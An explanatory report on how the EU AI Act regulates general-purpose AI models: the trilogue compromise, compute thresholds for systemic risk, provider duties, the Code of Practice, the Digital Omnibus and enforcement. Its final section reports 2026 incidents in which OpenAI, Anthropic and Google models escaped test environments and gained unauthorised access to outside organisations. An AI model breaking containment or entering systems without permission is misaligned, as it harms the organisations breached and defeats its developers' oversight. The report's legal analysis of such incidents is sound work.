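In the trilogues, Parliament defended duties for every foundation model, while the Council defended duties tied to high-risk uses. Spain, which took over the Council presidency in July 2023, sought a compromise through a tiered approach. Some duties would apply to all foundation models. Additional duties would apply to "very capable" foundation models and to general-purpose AI systems "at scale", meaning those with a very large number of users.

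### The dispute over tiers

Google set out its objections in October 2023 in *Considerations regarding a tiered approach for foundation models and general purpose AI*. It wanted lawmakers to regulate general-purpose AI only in high-risk applications, and to leave the most advanced models to a code of practice that the Commission would write with industry and AI experts. It argued for removing the tier for systems at scale because nobody had identified a specific risk that came with scale. It also said the number of users was a poor measure of risk, because a system with few users can have large consequences if they make decisions in critical sectors, while millions of people may use another system for trivial tasks.

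That is true, but scale is still relevant. Google itself accepted that wider use might make harm from known risks more likely.

In a joint paper in November 2023, France, Germany and Italy opposed binding rules for foundation models and proposed that developers regulate themselves through codes of conduct, with no sanctions at first. This was a change for France, whose Council presidency had proposed duties for developers in May 2022. By November 2023, France had a promising developer, Mistral AI, and Germany had Aleph Alpha, which probably explains part of the resistance. Gstrein, Haleem and Zwitter (2024), in *General-purpose AI regulation and the European Union AI Act*, also count Spain among the governments that challenged Parliament's approach.

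The negotiators reached a deal on 8 December 2023. They dropped the tier for systems at scale and kept two tiers for models, one for all general-purpose models and one for those with "systemic risk". Developers could use a code of practice to show that they complied, but the duties were binding. Parliament approved the final text in March 2024 by 523 votes to 46, and the Council did so in May.

### What the Act requires of model developers

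The final text no longer uses the term "foundation model". It defines a general-purpose AI model as one that displays "significant generality", is "capable of competently performing a wide range of distinct tasks" and can become part of many other systems. The definition applies regardless of how the developer sells the model or what purpose the developer declares. A general-purpose AI *system*, such as a chatbot, is a product built on such a model.

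"Significant generality" is hard to measure, so the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) give a rule of thumb. A model probably qualifies as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 floating-point operations (FLOP, basic calculations a computer performs) and it can generate language or turn text into images or video. An image-recognition service that only labels pictures would therefore probably not qualify, although the Council's 2022 definition covered it.

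Every provider of a general-purpose model must:

- keep technical documentation, including how it trained and tested the model, for the authorities
- give companies that build on the model the information they need to understand its capabilities and limits and to comply with the Act
- have a policy for complying with EU copyright law
- publish a sufficiently detailed summary of the training content

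These duties have applied since 2 August 2025, though models already on the market by then have until August 2027.

Providers of models with systemic risk have further duties. Under the European Commission's *Article 51*, the official text as amended to July 2026, a model is in this class if it has "high impact capabilities", or if the Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent. The law presumes high-impact capabilities once training uses more than 10^25 floating-point operations. Ten thousand chips that each sustain 400 trillion operations a second would reach that figure in about 29 days. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) put the cost of such training at tens of millions of euros, which only a handful of companies were then spending.

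Providers in this class must evaluate their models, including by attacking them to find weaknesses. They must assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the models and the hardware they run on against intruders.

GPT-3, which many of the 2021 submissions used as an example, took about 3 × 10^23 FLOP to train. It would count as a general-purpose model today, but its training used roughly a thirtieth of the computing power that triggers the presumption of systemic risk.

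Open-source developers get a partial exemption. If they publish the model's parameters and architecture under a free licence, they don't have to prepare the documentation for authorities and downstream companies, but they still need the copyright policy and the training summary. Steptoe's *Obligations for Providers of General-Purpose AI models* (2024) explains that the exemption ends if the model presents systemic risk. This gives volunteer projects much of the relief Creative Commons had asked for, but a large company can't avoid the strictest duties by releasing its best model under a free licence.

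The Commission can fine a provider of a general-purpose model up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

### Compute as a measure of risk

The compute threshold entered the negotiations late. According to *Regulating Foundation Models in the AI Act*, an early analysis of the deal, the Centre for the Governance of AI introduced the idea, and a prominent July 2023 paper had suggested 10^26 FLOP as one simple option. Negotiators considered figures from 10^21 to 10^26 FLOP.

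Google objected to the threshold because computing power measures what goes into a model, not what comes out. Two companies could train models with the same amount of computing power, but only one might check its data for bias and test its model continuously. Both models would fall on the same side of the threshold, though one would be much safer. Google preferred performance tests, which it compared to crash tests for cars.

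Google's example doesn't address the threshold's purpose, which is to determine which companies have to evaluate their models, not which models are unsafe. The careful company in the example would already have done much of that evaluation. Google also conceded that suitable benchmarks were "not commonly established". A company can estimate how much computing power it will use before training begins, but it can only test a model once it is finished.

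A more serious problem is that the threshold goes out of date. Google pointed to smaller models that performed surprisingly well and to models that learn from the outputs of larger ones. *Regulating Foundation Models in the AI Act* likewise predicted that better training data and methods would make small models more capable, so a fixed threshold would become less effective. A dangerous model could then fall below it.

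On paper, the Act addresses this by letting the Commission change the threshold and designate models that fall below it. SpringLex's *Annex XIII* (2024) reproduces the criteria for designation, which include the number of parameters, the size or quality of the training data, and the model's reach. The law presumes high impact on the market once 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access. User numbers, which Google wanted out of the law, therefore remain a ground for designation. A provider whose model crosses the compute threshold can also argue that the model presents no systemic risk. Whether this works depends on the Commission noticing a dangerous small model in time. The threshold in the amended text is still 10^25, as it was in 2023.

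### The CV-sorting tool under the final text

The ten-person recruitment firm remains the provider of a high-risk system, with the full set of high-risk duties. Unlike under the 2021 proposal, its supplier now has duties too, regardless of the supplier's terms of use. The French and Council drafts would have let the supplier avoid those duties by excluding high-risk uses. Under the final text, such an exclusion can still help a company argue that its own chatbot is not a high-risk system, but it does not affect the duties attached to the model.

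The supplier has to tell the firm what type of data it trained the model on, where the data came from and how the supplier selected it. The firm can use this information in the documentation it could not have written honestly under the 2021 draft. The firm can't demand everything, because the Act protects trade secrets, and a supplier could still describe its data in very general terms. If the supplier withholds required information, the firm can complain to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models.

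The firm might also want to train the model further on past job applications. The European Commission's *General FAQ* states that companies that modify a model become the provider of a new general-purpose model, with all the paperwork that involves, only in exceptional cases. The 2025 guidelines set the threshold at a third of the computing power used to train the original, which is far more than a ten-person firm could pay for.

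The final Act gave the firm less on bias than Parliament had offered. It requires developers of ordinary general-purpose models to describe their training data but not to check it for bias. It also dropped Parliament's protection against "take-it-or-leave-it" contracts, and the AI Office may only recommend voluntary model contract terms.

If the firm built its tool on a narrow model, trained only to pick out job titles and dates from CVs, the supplier would have none of these documentation duties, and the firm would have to negotiate for the information. *Regulating Foundation Models in the AI Act* calls this gap a potentially missed opportunity, since narrow models can also be trained on biased data.

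### The Code of Practice and fundamental rights

The Act describes companies' duties only briefly, so independent experts drafted a Code of Practice explaining how to meet them, with comments from companies, academics and civil society. The Commission published it on 10 July 2025. It has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety and security chapter applies only to developers of models with systemic risk.

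Signing the Code is voluntary. A company that does not sign has to show by other means that it meets the same legal duties, and can expect more questions from the AI Office. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI were among those that signed in the summer of 2025. xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta refused, arguing that the Code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act.

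The main complaint from civil society concerned fundamental rights, such as the right not to suffer discrimination. The safety chapter names four risks that signatories must always assess:

- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear harm
- loss of control over a model
- cyberattacks
- harmful manipulation

Developers must consider risks to fundamental rights when they look for further systemic risks, but they have much more freedom to conclude that there are none. In March 2025, several members of Parliament who had negotiated the Act objected to a draft of the Code on this point. They argued that a voluntary document was narrowing a law that Parliament and the Council had agreed on.

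The drafters' choice has some support in the Act, which defines systemic risk as risk "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of the most advanced models. Small models discriminate too, so one can argue that discrimination is not specific to large ones. But the same definition lists harm to fundamental rights among the effects that make a risk systemic, and under this argument that phrase would cover very little. A model that ranks applicants for thousands of employers can also spread one bias across a whole labour market, which a small firm's own model can't do.

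The Commission seems to prefer the broader reading. Its press release, *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026), includes threats to fundamental rights alongside the Code's four risks when it describes what providers of the most advanced models must address. But a press release does not change the Code, and the broader reading's practical effect will depend on whether the AI Office ever questions a developer that has assessed only those four risks.

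The Berkeley risk-management profile by Barrett, Newman, Nonnecke, Madkour and others is also meant to help developers comply with the Act. A revised version, the *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI and Foundation Models*, appeared in January 2025, six months before the Code. It adapts NIST's voluntary framework to general-purpose models, with steps for identifying, measuring and managing their risks. Following the profile has no legal effect under the Act.

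### The Digital Omnibus

In July 2026 the EU amended the Act through the Digital Omnibus on AI, a law meant to simplify it. The biggest change was to delay the rules for high-risk systems, which were due to apply from August 2026. They will now apply from 2 December 2027, or from 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already covers.

The timetable for the general-purpose rules did not change, so the language-model company has had duties since August 2025. The recruitment firm and its customers have until the end of 2027 to comply.

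The Omnibus also affects the exemption for using sensitive data to test for bias, which the 2021 draft limited to providers of high-risk systems. The Commission proposed extending it to developers of AI models. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which marks the changes to the Act, shows that the amended text now refers to a new Article 4a for the exemption, which still permits testing but does not require it.

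The reform also made the AI Office responsible for enforcing the rules for AI systems whose provider developed the underlying model, such as a chatbot from the company that trained its model. National authorities supervise most other systems, including the recruitment firm's.

### Enforcement since August 2026

For the first year, the AI Office could ask for cooperation but could not punish anyone. Since 2 August 2026, it has been able to demand documents and access to models, restrict a model's access to the market, and impose fines, as Stan (2026) reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*.

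The procedure is in the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), in force since 10 August. A case can run as follows:

1. The Commission asks the company for information.
2. If it wants to test the model, it issues a decision that specifies the access it needs. This can include the source code, the model's weights (the numbers that training produced) and everything the company's own employees can see. The Commission can also make the company switch off logging, so that the company can't watch the tests.
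3. It may appoint outside experts, after checking for ties to the company, including any contracts over at least the previous 12 months.
4. It opens formal proceedings and sends the company its preliminary findings. The company has at least 21 days to reply.
5. It imposes a fine or closes the case.

The Commission can act before opening proceedings, for example by keeping a model off the market, if it has initial evidence of a breach and sees an urgent risk of serious damage.

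The AI Office has strong powers but a small staff. In mid-2026, 40 of its 140 staff worked on AI safety (Agence Europe, *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*). The unit that evaluates models had 36 people when enforcement began (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). Outside experts can supplement the staff, and the Act also provides for a scientific panel of 60 independent specialists.

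The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. Mätzler writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that developers of models with systemic risk received additional questions about their extra duties.

The first difficult cases had already arisen. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. Anthropic then reported that a Claude model had reached the internet during testing and gained unauthorised access to three organisations. In September, Google disclosed that a Gemini model had entered three companies' systems during a cybersecurity test (Soares, 2026, *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*).

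OpenAI and Anthropic voluntarily gave the AI Office documents, but the office found them insufficient and sent formal requests, according to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, said in October that the requests covered security, outside evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models. By 6 December the Commission was still assessing the two companies' replies and had not opened formal proceedings, although Bloomberg had reported that proceedings could start that month or in January (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*).

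Lawyers doubt that the Act applies to these incidents. It excludes "any research, testing or development activity" on a model before it goes on the market, and the breaches happened during tests. The exclusion does not cover testing in real-world conditions, and an agent inside another company's servers is plainly operating in the real world. But the Act defines real-world testing as testing a system for its intended purpose, a definition that fits a planned trial much better than an agent's escape.

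The Commission has better arguments than that one. If a company had already released the model it was testing, the exclusion would not apply. Also, under the 2025 guidelines, a model's lifecycle begins with its main training run, so its developer would have to assess systemic risks long before the first sale. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. But the guidelines do not bind the courts, and a company facing a fine of 3% of its turnover would have good reason to ask the EU's Court of Justice whether the Commission has interpreted the exclusion correctly.
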